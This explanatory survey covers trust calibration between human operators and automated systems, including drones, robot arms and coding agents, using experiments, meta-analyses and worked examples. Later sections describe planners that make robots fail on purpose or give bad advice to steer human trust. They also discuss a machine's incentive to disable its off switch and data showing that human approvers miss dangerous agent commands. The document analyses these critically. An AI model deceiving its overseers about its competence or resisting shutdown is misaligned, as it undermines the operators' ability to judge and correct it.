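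False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate machine can produce many of them. Suppose the drone takes 1,000 images and the walker appears in 10. Its software flags 9 of those 10 and about 50 (5%) of the other 990. The software has classified about 95% of the images correctly, but only 9 of its 59 alerts are real. An operator who checks a dozen alerts and finds nothing may well stop checking them. That would be a mistake, because an alert still raises the chance that the walker is in the image from 1% to about 15%.

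### Automation bias

*Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* describes automation bias as a form of inappropriate reliance in which people defer to a system "even when contradictory evidence is available". Researchers distinguish two kinds of error that this bias can cause. In an error of commission, the operator follows bad advice, such as sending rescuers to a heat source that the ordinary video clearly shows is a rock. In an error of omission, the operator misses something because the machine did not flag it.

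Errors of omission are hard to prevent because skipping unflagged images is nearly always harmless. In the example above, the software leaves 941 images unflagged and the walker is in one of them, so an operator who skips them all will be right 940 times. Telling operators to check everything would use up most of the time the software saves, and few people could stay attentive through hundreds of images of empty hillsides. The same software can therefore lead an operator to ignore its alerts too often and to trust too readily that unflagged images are empty.

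### How researchers measure trust

Nobody can observe trust directly, so researchers infer it from people's words, actions and bodily responses. Bonnie Muir's questionnaires, from the 1980s and 1990s, asked operators to rate a machine on qualities such as predictability and dependability. Jian and colleagues developed another widely used questionnaire. According to *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023), they asked students to rate how closely various words related to trust in general, trust between people and trust in automated systems, then grouped the words into 12 factors and built the questionnaire from them.

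Each kind of measure can be high or low for reasons unrelated to trust.

| Measure | Apparent sign of trust | Another explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | High ratings | The last flight happened to go well |
| Interventions | The operator rarely takes over | The operator is too busy to take over |
| Gaze | Few glances at the raw video | The operator is reading a map |
| Heart rate or sweating | The operator seems calm | The search is not urgent |

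The measures therefore often disagree. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey of research on trust in autonomous systems, describes a flight experiment in which pilots worked with partly reliable data. The systems' reliability affected the outcome but had no measurable effect on how much trust the pilots reported. With only a questionnaire, the researchers might have concluded that reliability did not matter.

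Timing is another source of disagreement. A questionnaire at the end of a session asks for one overall judgement, while interventions record what the operator did at particular moments. An operator who trusted the drone on the hillside and took over in the woods might give it a middling score, which hides good calibration. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking for a rating after every decision, although constant questions add to the workload and may make people think about trust more than they otherwise would. (Some machines also estimate their operator's trust from such signals and adapt to it.)

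### What moves trust

Operators' trust seems to depend most on the machine's reliability. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (2021) cites a meta-analysis by Hancock and colleagues in which factors related to a robot's performance, such as reliability and failure rate, influenced trust most. Hancock and colleagues also called for more experiments on human factors, so the ranking may partly reflect what researchers had chosen to study. *The Effects of Interaction Conflicts, Levels of Automation, and Frequency of Automation* (2023) describes similar results from route planning, where a high error rate lowered people's trust. It also cites a study in which unexpected robot behaviour reduced trust less when the robot explained its decisions.

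Several experiments cited in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) found that failures tend to change trust more than successes do. This asymmetry can cause disuse even if the operator notices every result. Suppose each correct detection by a drone raises the operator's trust by 1 point and each error lowers it by 4. Trust then stays level only if the drone is right 80% of the time. A drone that is right 75% of the time would lose 25 points of trust over 100 detections, even though it is more accurate than an operator who is right 70% of the time. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* also cites a 2007 meta-analysis by Wickens and Dixon, which estimated that automation starts to improve performance at about 70% reliability. That figure is a rough average, and the real threshold depends on how well the person would do alone.

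The timing of failures also affects trust, and some of this effect is reasonable. Suppose an operator with no prior information estimates the drone's reliability as (successes + 1) / (flights + 2), which is what Bayes' rule gives if every level of reliability is equally likely at the start. A failure on the first flight lowers the estimate from 0.50 to 0.33, while a failure after 19 successes lowers it only from 0.95 to 0.91. After 20 flights with one failure, the estimate is 0.91 regardless of when the failure happened. But an operator who stops using the drone after a bad first flight will never see the 19 successes that would have corrected the estimate. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control* describes an experiment with a similar pattern, in which people were slower to return to autonomous operation after reliability improved than they had been to leave it.

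Workload affects trust and reliance differently. A busy operator relies on the drone more and checks it less because there is no time to do otherwise. Parasuraman and Riley list workload, along with the automation's reliability and consistency, among the factors that affect how well people monitor it. Operators of a consistently reliable machine have few chances to learn what its failures look like. Long spells of supervision can also reduce their awareness of the situation, which becomes dangerous when they have to take over.

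How much an operator should rely on a machine depends on the risk as well as on trust. In the earlier example of the emergency pack, the drone needed a belief of 0.9 before flying to the valley and 0.98 before dropping the pack without asking. Likewise, an operator who correctly believes that the drone identifies the right area 95% of the time should let it choose where to fly but not where to drop its only pack. Withholding permission for the drop is not disuse, even though the operator's trust is high and accurate.

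Experience can make people rely on automation more without making them better at judging it. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* describes experiments by Victor Riley in which 34 professional pilots tended to use automation more than 30 students, but both groups reacted in much the same way when its reliability changed. Individuals also differed widely. A person's general tendency to trust machines poorly predicts whether they will misuse them. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which people who scored high on a test of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures when its reliability was constant, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the machine can do, but regard this as a question for further research.

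### Do experienced users of a coding agent trust it better?

Laboratory experiments seldom last long enough to show how reliance develops over months. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports on longer use of Claude Code, the company's software agent for writing and running code. By default at the time, users had to approve each action, but they could choose full auto-approval instead. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

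Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn is the period between the agent starting work and stopping. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action in advance to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, because a user who approves every action can refuse a bad one before it happens and so has less reason to interrupt.

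If experienced users have learned when to trust the agent, their trust has become better calibrated. But a change in supervision style alone could produce the same figures. This could happen if users interrupted 21% of turns under auto-approval and 1% when approving actions by hand, regardless of experience, and all sessions had the same number of turns.

- New users, 20% auto-approval: 0.2 × 21% + 0.8 × 1% = 5%
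- Experienced users, 40% auto-approval: 0.4 × 21% + 0.6 × 1% = 9%

The rates of 21% and 1% are invented, but they reproduce both of Anthropic's interruption rates even if no one gets better at judging the agent. Anthropic mentions two other explanations: experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and the default settings push new users towards approving each action. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it before reaching 750 sessions.

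To test calibration, researchers would need to know whether users interrupt when the agent is going wrong. Two users might each interrupt 9 turns out of 100, while the agent makes a serious mistake in 10. If one user catches 8 of the mistakes and the other catches 1, only the first is well calibrated, even though their interruption rates are identical.

In Anthropic's data on why people interrupt an agent, the most common reason, at 32%, was to provide missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% because the user wanted to change the requirements. Many interruptions are therefore weak evidence of whether the user had spotted an error. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic could not inspect the conversations by hand because of privacy restrictions.

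Approving actions by hand does not guarantee much scrutiny either. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove people are careless. But the company also ran a controlled experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

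This is strong evidence of errors of commission, although the testers had none of their own work at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that human review works badly. Outside the experiment, users were more critical of larger decisions. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests.

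In light of the experiment, the rise in auto-approval from 20% to over 40% in the February figures may exaggerate how much reliance on the agent grew. If people who approve actions by hand rarely refuse any, then some users who switched to auto-approval would already have been relying on the agent almost completely.

How much work people delegate is better evidence of calibration. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (Anthropic, 2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. In a typical session, each instruction from a novice in the subject led to about 5 actions by the agent, compared with 12 for an expert. After adjusting for the type and value of the work, 15% of novices' sessions had verified success, such as code that passed its tests, compared with 28% to 33% for users at intermediate level or above. People who delegated more therefore tended to be those for whom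 delegation worked, as we would expect if their trust was well calibrated. But Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and users may look more expert when a session goes well. Knowing a subject is also different from having experience with the tool, so the study doesn't show that using Claude Code for longer improves calibration.

Anthropic suggests that people may be giving agents too little autonomy overall. It compares the longest turns in Claude Code, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with an estimate by METR, an AI evaluation organisation, that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take people nearly five hours. As Anthropic acknowledges, the two figures are not directly comparable. METR's figure is the time a person would need, and an agent could finish the same task in 40 minutes. A user might also reasonably refuse to leave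 an agent alone with a task it has a 50% chance of failing.

### When does a team beat its better member?

If people relied on machines only when it helped, a person and an AI together should do at least as well as the better of the two alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone tested this in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. A positive value means the combination did better.

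| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the person was better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination still did worse than the better of the two alone. In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, so trusting the AI too much or too little is an obvious possible cause. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to follow it.

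They illustrate this with an experiment that used the same interface and the same AI accuracy for different tasks. In detecting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI again 73% and the two together 90%. If their errors were independent, someone who always knew whether to choose the person's answer or the AI's would have been right about 88% of the time for the reviews and 95% for the birds. The people classifying birds came close to that, while those judging reviews would have done better by accepting every answer the AI gave.

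The type of task also mattered. Human-AI combinations did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). When the task was to create something, such as text or images, the average effect was positive (g = 0.19) but not significantly different from zero, and only 34 effect sizes came from such tasks. Neither explanations nor displays of the AI's confidence made a significant difference overall.

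These results do not show that drones should search without people. Vaccaro and colleagues included only experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together, which excludes tasks that neither can do alone. In a drone search, an operator without the thermal camera and a drone without the information from the family's phone call may each be nearly useless. The comparison is also a hard test for the team, because its score is compared with the higher of the two solo scores, which will sometimes be higher by luck.

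The experiments are old by AI standards, and the results had already begun to change within the sample. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall effect in either direction. But the earlier pattern returned in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. Combinations again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

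Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes in *AutoAnalysis* come from experiments that also tested the AI alone, so the negative result is based on a small part of the data. The AI agents may also have missed studies or extracted the wrong numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they call a sanity check. Even so, two largely separate sets of studies give results in the same direction, so the original result is unlikely to be due only to older AI.

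Dividing the work may help more than asking the person to approve or reject a complete answer. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled separate parts of the task (p = 0.031 for the comparison with the better of the two). This is like the drone classifying heat sources on the hillside while the operator classifies those in the woods. The result compares different experiments, so other differences between them could explain the advantage.

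Many experiments also gave people little chance to learn how much to trust the machine. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Participants typically completed about 30 trials in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions with that feedback.

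Feedback seemed to change the effect of explanations. When people received explanations without feedback, human-machine combinations did worse than the better member alone (g = −0.31). When they received both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3), but its 95% credible interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero. No experiment in the set had deliberately varied feedback, and only 24 effect sizes came from conditions with both. An effect of feedback is still plausible, because an explanation of why the drone marked a heat source can sound convincing whether or not the drone is right, and people learn which explanations to believe by finding out what was there.

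In a real search, this feedback is incomplete. Rescuers check the heat sources that the operator accepts and report what they find, but usually nobody checks the ones the operator rejects, so the operator rarely finds out that a rejected suggestion was good. Over time, operators can learn to stop following bad advice, but they have much less chance to discover that they are ignoring good advice.

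## Should the machine try to shape the operator's trust?

Operators who reject a drone's good advice seldom find out that it was good, so their trust may stay too low for a long time. The drone's software could try to correct this by estimating the operator's trust and choosing actions that change it, such as starting with easy searches to build a record of success. Whether higher trust would help the team depends on how well the drone performs.

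### When more trust helps

Suppose the operator succeeds in 80% of searches when flying by hand. An operator with low trust takes over from the drone with probability 0.7, and one with high trust takes over with probability 0.2. If these interventions don't depend on how well the drone is doing at the time, then:

team success = P(operator intervenes) × 0.8 + P(operator does not intervene) × drone's success rate

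| Drone's success rate | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.845 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.92 |
| 60% | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 | 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.64 |

Higher trust helps only if the drone succeeds more often than the operator, which here means more than 80% of the time. Software that always tried to raise trust would therefore make a weak drone more harmful.

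The two rows could also describe the same drone on an open hillside and in woodland. Calibrated trust would be high on the hillside and low in the woodland. If half the searches take place in each, the team succeeds 83% of the time with calibrated trust, compared with 79% when trust is always low and 78% when it is always high. The software should therefore sometimes lower trust as well as raise it.

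### The trust-POMDP

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a planner that can do both, a POMDP whose hidden variable is the person's trust. In their task, a robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time the arm reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object themselves. The team scores the following points.

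| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The arm succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The arm fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planner works as follows.

1. The software holds a belief about the person's trust, on a scale from 1 to 7.
2. For each object, it predicts how likely the person is to step in at each level of trust.
3. It chooses the object that gives the best expected score over the whole task, including the effect on later trust.
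4. It observes whether the person steps in and updates its belief. For example, stepping in to save the glass suggests low trust.
5. It predicts how the outcome will change the person's trust, then returns to step 2.

Step 2 converts trust into b, the person's own estimate of the chance that the arm will succeed with that object. The prediction is then:

value = b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure

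P(person lets the arm continue) = 1 / (1 + exp(−value))

This is the Boltzmann model with two actions, β = 1 and a value of zero for stepping in. If b is 0.6 for the glass, the value of letting the arm continue is 1.8 − 3.6 = −1.8, and the person does so only 14% of the time. If b rises to 0.9, the value is 1.8 and the person lets the arm continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in b increases the probability only from 65% to 71%. Trust therefore affects the person's choice most when failure would be serious.

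For step 5, the model multiplies the old trust by one number, adds another and allows for random variation. The numbers depend on the outcome. Chen and colleagues estimated them from 222 people who watched videos of the arm online and rated their trust after each object. Trust rose when the arm succeeded, fell when it failed, and stayed level or dropped slightly when the person stepped in. People with high trust lost more of it after a failure than people with low trust.

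The evidence for a link between trust and intervention is weaker. The model that included trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.4 and −156.4), even though it had more parameters.

### Why the arm moved the bottles first

Chen and colleagues tested the planner with 201 people online, who responded to videos, and 20 people in a laboratory, who worked with a real arm. The arm always succeeded, but participants did not know this in advance. About half of each group worked with the trust-POMDP and half with a planner that ignored changes in trust.

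The planner that ignored trust started with the glass because it carried the highest reward, and many people stopped it. The trust-POMDP started with the bottles and left the glass until last. People seldom object to an arm picking up a sealed plastic bottle, even if they don't trust it, and each success makes them more willing to let it handle the glass.

Online, people intervened 54% less often for the can and 31% less often for the glass when the trust-POMDP was used. In the laboratory, nobody intervened for the can, and people intervened 71% less often for the glass. Teams with the trust-POMDP scored significantly higher both online (p = 0.006) and in the laboratory (p = 0.004).

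Average trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two planners. The trust-POMDP seems to have helped mainly by leaving the glass until people had seen the arm succeed several times. A designer could get the same order from a simple rule, such as starting with the least risky object. The experiments therefore show that the order matters, but not that the arm has to estimate each person's trust to find a good order.

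### Failing on purpose

In a further analysis, Chen and colleagues assumed the arm would drop the glass 90% of the time. Letting it continue would then be worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points on average, so the person ought to step in. They also allowed the arm to fail deliberately with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 point to 0.3.

The planner's policy is for the arm to reach for the can first, to test how much the person trusts it. If the person steps in, trust is already low and the arm has no reason to fail on purpose. If the person lets it continue, the arm deliberately fails with the bottles, to make the person more likely to step in when it reaches for the glass.

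In 10,000 simulated runs, this policy averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The researchers did not test it with people.

With the lower reward for bottles, failing with all three gives up 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least about 12 percentage points more likely to save the glass (0.9 / 7.8). With the original reward, failing would give up 3 points and need to make the person about 38 percentage points more likely to do so.

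The policy also depends on the arm's limited options. The arm must eventually reach for every object and cannot speak, so it can only prompt the person to save the glass by appearing less competent. If it could leave the glass for the person or switch on a warning light, it would not need to drop anything. The simulation did not include an arm with either option.

### Trust as part of the task

In the trust-POMDP, trust matters only for its effect on the team's score. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, made trust a requirement of the task itself, written in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must happen and in what order. In their example, an automated car must visit three junctions in a given order. The driver's trust must never fall below 2 on a seven-point scale,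 and on arrival there must be at least a 50% chance that it is 6 or higher.

The software looks for the route most likely to meet all these conditions. Different roads have different incidents, such as a pedestrian crossing or an oncoming truck, so the route determines which incidents the driver sees the car handle. The software predicts how these incidents will affect trust using a model based on an earlier online study of 100 people.

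Twenty-one people tried the system in a driving simulator, taking both the trust-aware route and the shortest route for each of two tasks. On the trust-aware routes, 85% of drives met all the conditions and average trust was 4.60. On the shortest routes, the figures were 77.5% and 4.39. Yu and colleagues report no significance test for these differences. With about 40 drives of each kind, the difference in success rate amounts to only three drives, so it could easily be due to chance.

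Both trust conditions in the example set a minimum. A rule that kept trust high would lower the search drone team's success in the woods from 0.74 to 0.64. The same logic could also express a maximum, which would suit a machine that can detect when it is entering conditions it handles badly.

After the experiment, drivers said they might have trusted the car more if they had noticed it braking earlier for pedestrians. Braking earlier would give them a better reason to trust the car than choosing a different road would.

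### Repairing trust after a failure

A machine can also try to win back lost trust. Researchers have mostly studied four kinds of message: an apology, an explanation, a denial of responsibility and a promise to do better.

In a 2025 meta-analysis of 22 studies with 3,763 participants, Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert compared messages meant to repair trust with making no attempt at repair. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect was small. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) quotes Esterwood calling the effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful".

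Repeated failures make repair harder. In an earlier experiment by Esterwood and Robert, described by the University of Michigan, none of the four messages fully restored trust after three failures. Denials and promises can also backfire. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) reviews experiments in which a denial sometimes did worse than no repair. In *Robot Broken Promise?*, trust fell significantly further when a robot broke a promise than when it had only apologised. A drone with a 60% success rate will break a promise to get the next search right 40% of the time.

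Explanations seem more useful when the machine had a good reason for what it did. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game with a robot teammate. Halfway through, the robot did not come when called because it was helping somebody leave the building. Half the players got the message "I'm busy", and the others were told that the robot had to help someone evacuate first. The robot came back after 30 seconds in both cases. Players rated their trust from 1 to 10 during the game.

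| Time of rating | "I'm busy" | With the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after it | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The explanation did little to reduce the initial drop in trust, but trust recovered further by the end (p = 0.026). An operator may therefore seem unconvinced by a good explanation at first. A longer questionnaire gave weaker evidence, because scores fell by almost the same amount in both groups (6.4 and 5.8 points). "I'm busy" is also a curt reply, so politeness may account for some of the difference.

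An apology may improve how people feel about a machine without changing what they think it can do. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot that apologised with a sad face recovered 44% of the trust it had lost in a delivery task and 38% in an information-gathering task. The gains came mostly from ratings of its communication, and much less from ratings of its competence. This is reasonable, since a sad face is not evidence that the robot will do better next time.

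Most of this research judges a message by how much trust it restores, but restoring trust can lower the team's success rate. If a drone that succeeds 60% of the time apologises and the operator's trust goes from low to high as a result, the team's success rate falls by 10 percentage points. A message that reports a genuine repair is safer. In an example from *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025), a robot attributes a mistake to a smudged camera and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. If this is true, the operator has good reason to expect fewer mistakes.

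### Keeping trust sufficient for the task

Webb and Hunt (2026) argue in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* that teams should aim for trust that is "good enough" for the current task, which they call satisficing. If trust is too low, the robot can try to raise it, or the operator can take more control so that the task requires less trust. If trust is too high, the robot can warn the operator about its own limits.

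In the drone search, for example, suppose the mission needs a success rate of at least 85%. With the 95% drone, an operator with low trust intervenes in 70% of searches, and the team succeeds 84.5% of the time. The team would reach the target if the operator intervened in 66% of searches, so trust needs to rise only a little. With the 60% drone, no level of trust is enough, because even an operator who always took over would succeed only 80% of the time. The team would need a better drone, more help or an easier task.

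Aiming only for sufficient trust gives up some performance, because high trust would have raised the team's success rate to 0.92. But it also reduces the loss if the drone flies into woodland and its own success rate drops to 0.60 before the operator notices. The team's success rate then falls to 0.64 if the operator's trust is high, but only to 0.73 if it is just sufficient. Webb and colleagues also suggest that aiming for sufficient trust may help avoid overtrust.

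Webb and Hunt propose a three-stage cycle. Before a mission, the team surveys the operators' trust, trains them on where the robot may fail and agrees when its level of autonomy should change. During the mission, software estimates trust from behaviour, such as how often people intervene, and compares it with the level of trust the next task requires. Afterwards, the team uses the logs to check those estimates.

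The evidence so far supports only parts of this cycle. *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams* (2024) describes an experiment in which 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter each worked with two unfamiliar robots. The researchers interrupted some participants' communication with the robots. *Co-Movement and Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2024) reports that these participants ended with an average trust of 60.5%, compared with 81.1% for the others. One participant said of a robot that had not come to help, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead."

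Changes in trust also correlated with how closely people's movements matched those of the robot they used most. Software might therefore be able to estimate trust without asking the operator, although a correlation from 22 people is a weak basis for controlling a robot in an emergency. Nobody has tested the whole cycle, or shown that teams with sufficient trust perform better than teams that only try to repair trust after each failure.

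### Is this manipulation?

A robot arm that drops bottles on purpose leads the person to believe that it can't handle bottles, when its real weakness is the glass. Chen and colleagues describe this policy as calibrating trust, because it makes the person more likely to step in at the right moment. But their model uses a single number for trust in the whole arm, so it can't represent the person's false belief about bottles.

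The policy also depends on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people will not expect the robot to deceive them. An operator who discovered the deception could no longer tell whether a later failure was genuine. In *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025), people ran into a hazard while working with a human or robotic partner. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, the explanation repaired every aspect of trust that the researchers measured. When it said it had knowingly taken a risky route because it was faster, people's view of its ability recovered, but their view of its benevolence and integrity did not. A deliberate failure is also a choice and, unlike the risky route, is meant to mislead, so the machine would find it hard to repair the damage to trust.

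Defenders of the policy can reply that the arm and the person share an objective, so the arm does not work against the person's interests, and that a dropped plastic bottle does far less harm than a broken glass. They can also point out that designers cannot avoid influencing trust. Even the planner that ignored trust affected it, by reaching for the glass first and alarming people who had no reason yet to rely on the arm.

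That defence depends on the machine's model of the operator being right. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that scouts 15 sites and advises a person whether to wear heavy protective gear at each one. One version used the assumption that people with low trust do the opposite of what the robot recommends. Under that assumption, the best policy was to give these people bad advice on purpose and to lower the trust of undecided people.

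When the simulated people behaved this way and started with low trust in an accurate robot, the manipulative policy averaged −768 points. When they ignored the advice and used their own judgement, it averaged −809, compared with −711 for a policy designed for that behaviour. Guo and colleagues found that a bonus for gaining trust removed most of the manipulation, but some remained at the last site, where the robot had no later advice that trust could affect.

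Deliberate failure also makes the current search less likely to succeed. Suppose the operator has high trust in the 60% drone. If the drone fails a search on purpose, that search can succeed only if the operator takes over, so its chance of success falls from 0.64 to 0.16. Even if this always switched the operator to low trust, each later search's chance of success would rise by only 0.10, so it would take five more searches to make up the loss. No rescue service could justify this in a real emergency. But in a training exercise, operators could agree beforehand that some failures would be staged, which would remove most of the deception.

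Moving the bottles first is easier to defend because the successes are real, but they are only weak evidence that the arm can handle the glass. If the arm dropped glasses 90% of the time, moving the bottles first would still build trust that the arm did not deserve. A robot can also influence people without misleading them. *Robots that Take Advantage of Human Trust* (Losey and Sadigh, 2019) shows that a robot can exploit people's assumption that its actions are rational, but that planning around this assumption can also lead it to move in ways that communicate its objective.

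### Showing the machine's real confidence

The machine could instead tell the operator how likely it is to succeed. If the drone displayed 95% on the hillside and 60% in the woods, the operator could intervene less on the hillside and more in the woods. This would give the 83% success rate from the earlier example without staging anything. An arm that warned "I will probably drop this" before reaching for the glass would also show the operator the real problem, which dropping bottles does not do.

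Webb and Hunt recommend that robots signal their uncertainty and warn people about their limits. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* similarly suggests showing people a confidence score and evidence they can check, such as a photograph. Neither paper tested whether these measures improve a team's performance.

A confidence display helps only if its numbers are accurate. If the drone displays 95% in the woods when its true success rate is 60%, the operator will intervene too little and the team's success rate will fall to 64%. Operators also need to know their own success rate, because a displayed confidence of 75% is a reason to take over only if they would succeed more often than that.

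Even accurate numbers may not help much, since confidence displays had no significant overall effect in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis. A busy operator may overlook a number on a screen but would probably notice a dropped bottle. But a machine can make its limits just as noticeable without deception. For example, an arm that is likely to drop the glass could stop short of it and wait for the person to pick it up.

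## When should the machine defer to the operator?

A machine defers when it lets the operator's command override its own estimate of the best action. For example, a robot arm might stop short of a glass and wait for the person beside it to decide what to do. This works if the person is paying attention and handles glasses better than the arm does. But operators can also be mistaken, overloaded or unconscious, and the person at the controls may have no authority to use them. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) give the example of a self-driving car, which should let its owner take over if she thinks it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident.

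### What the operator's judgement is worth

Suppose the drone detects a heat source under some trees and could descend for a closer look. Descending earns 10 points if the way down is clear, which has a probability of 0.6, and loses 10 if the drone hits a branch. Staying up earns nothing. The drone can descend at once, or propose the descent and let the operator approve or cancel it. The operator judges correctly with probability q, whether or not the way is clear.

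- Act alone: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- Defer: 0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

Deferring is better when q, the probability that the operator is right, is above 0.6. The value is 2 points when the machine doesn't defer. Deferring raises it to 4 points if the operator is right 80% of the time, and to 6 if the operator is always right.

The threshold matches the drone's own 0.6 because the possible gain and loss are the same size. In that case, if the action looks worthwhile, the machine should defer only when the operator's probability of being right is higher than the machine's confidence in the action. A drone that is 95% confident would therefore bypass an operator who is right 90% of the time. If the true probability of a clear descent is still 0.6, the drone averages 2 points by acting alone, compared with 5 if it had deferred.

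The software can also misjudge the operator. If it estimates q at 0.5 when the true value is 0.9, the drone acts alone and gives up 3 points. If it makes the opposite mistake, the drone defers to an operator who is only guessing and gives up 1 point.

If waiting for an answer loses c points, the threshold for the operator's accuracy rises to 0.6 + c/10. With a 1-point loss, the machine should wait only if the operator is right more than 70% of the time. If the delay loses more than 4 points, the machine should not wait even for an operator who is always right.

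An operator can be worth consulting even if they aren't good at the whole task. In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) simulated an agent crossing a grid to which lava had been added after its original training. At each step the agent chose whether to act or ask, while a simulated human chose whether to trust it or oversee it. The human didn't know the destination and corrected the agent by picking a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask near lava and act alone elsewhere, and it reached its goal without touching any lava. However, the human in this model can't intervene unless the agent asks, so safety depends on the agent learning to ask in the right places.

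### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, used a similar choice to study why a machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't achieve the objective once it is off. In their game, the robot has three options:

1. It can act immediately, bypassing the human.
2. It can propose the action and wait, which lets the human either allow it or switch the robot off.
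3. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero.

The action has some value to the human, positive or negative. The human knows this value, but the robot has only a belief about it. The robot's goal is to get the best result for the human.

If the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both a good and a bad outcome. The gain from waiting is the smaller of the expected benefit from the cases where the action is good and the expected harm from the cases where it is bad. For the drone's descent, these are 0.6 × 10 = 6 and 0.4 × 10 = 4. The gain is therefore 4, the difference between acting alone and deferring to a perfect operator.

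The result depends on the human's choice carrying information. If lightning sometimes hit the off switch at random, the robot would gain nothing by exposing the switch to it. Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model them with a version of the Boltzmann model, in which people make more mistakes when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then:

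gain from waiting = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × P(correction)

Responsiveness is how much more likely the human is to allow the action as its value rises. A correction is any case where the human reverses what the robot would have done by itself. The first term is the benefit of corrections being related to the action's value, and the second is the loss if corrections came at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply this to an automated car taking a toddler to preschool. The software's uncertainty about what it should do is low, so σ² is small, and the toddler's button-pressing has little to do with how well the car is driving. Both facts count against giving the toddler an off switch.

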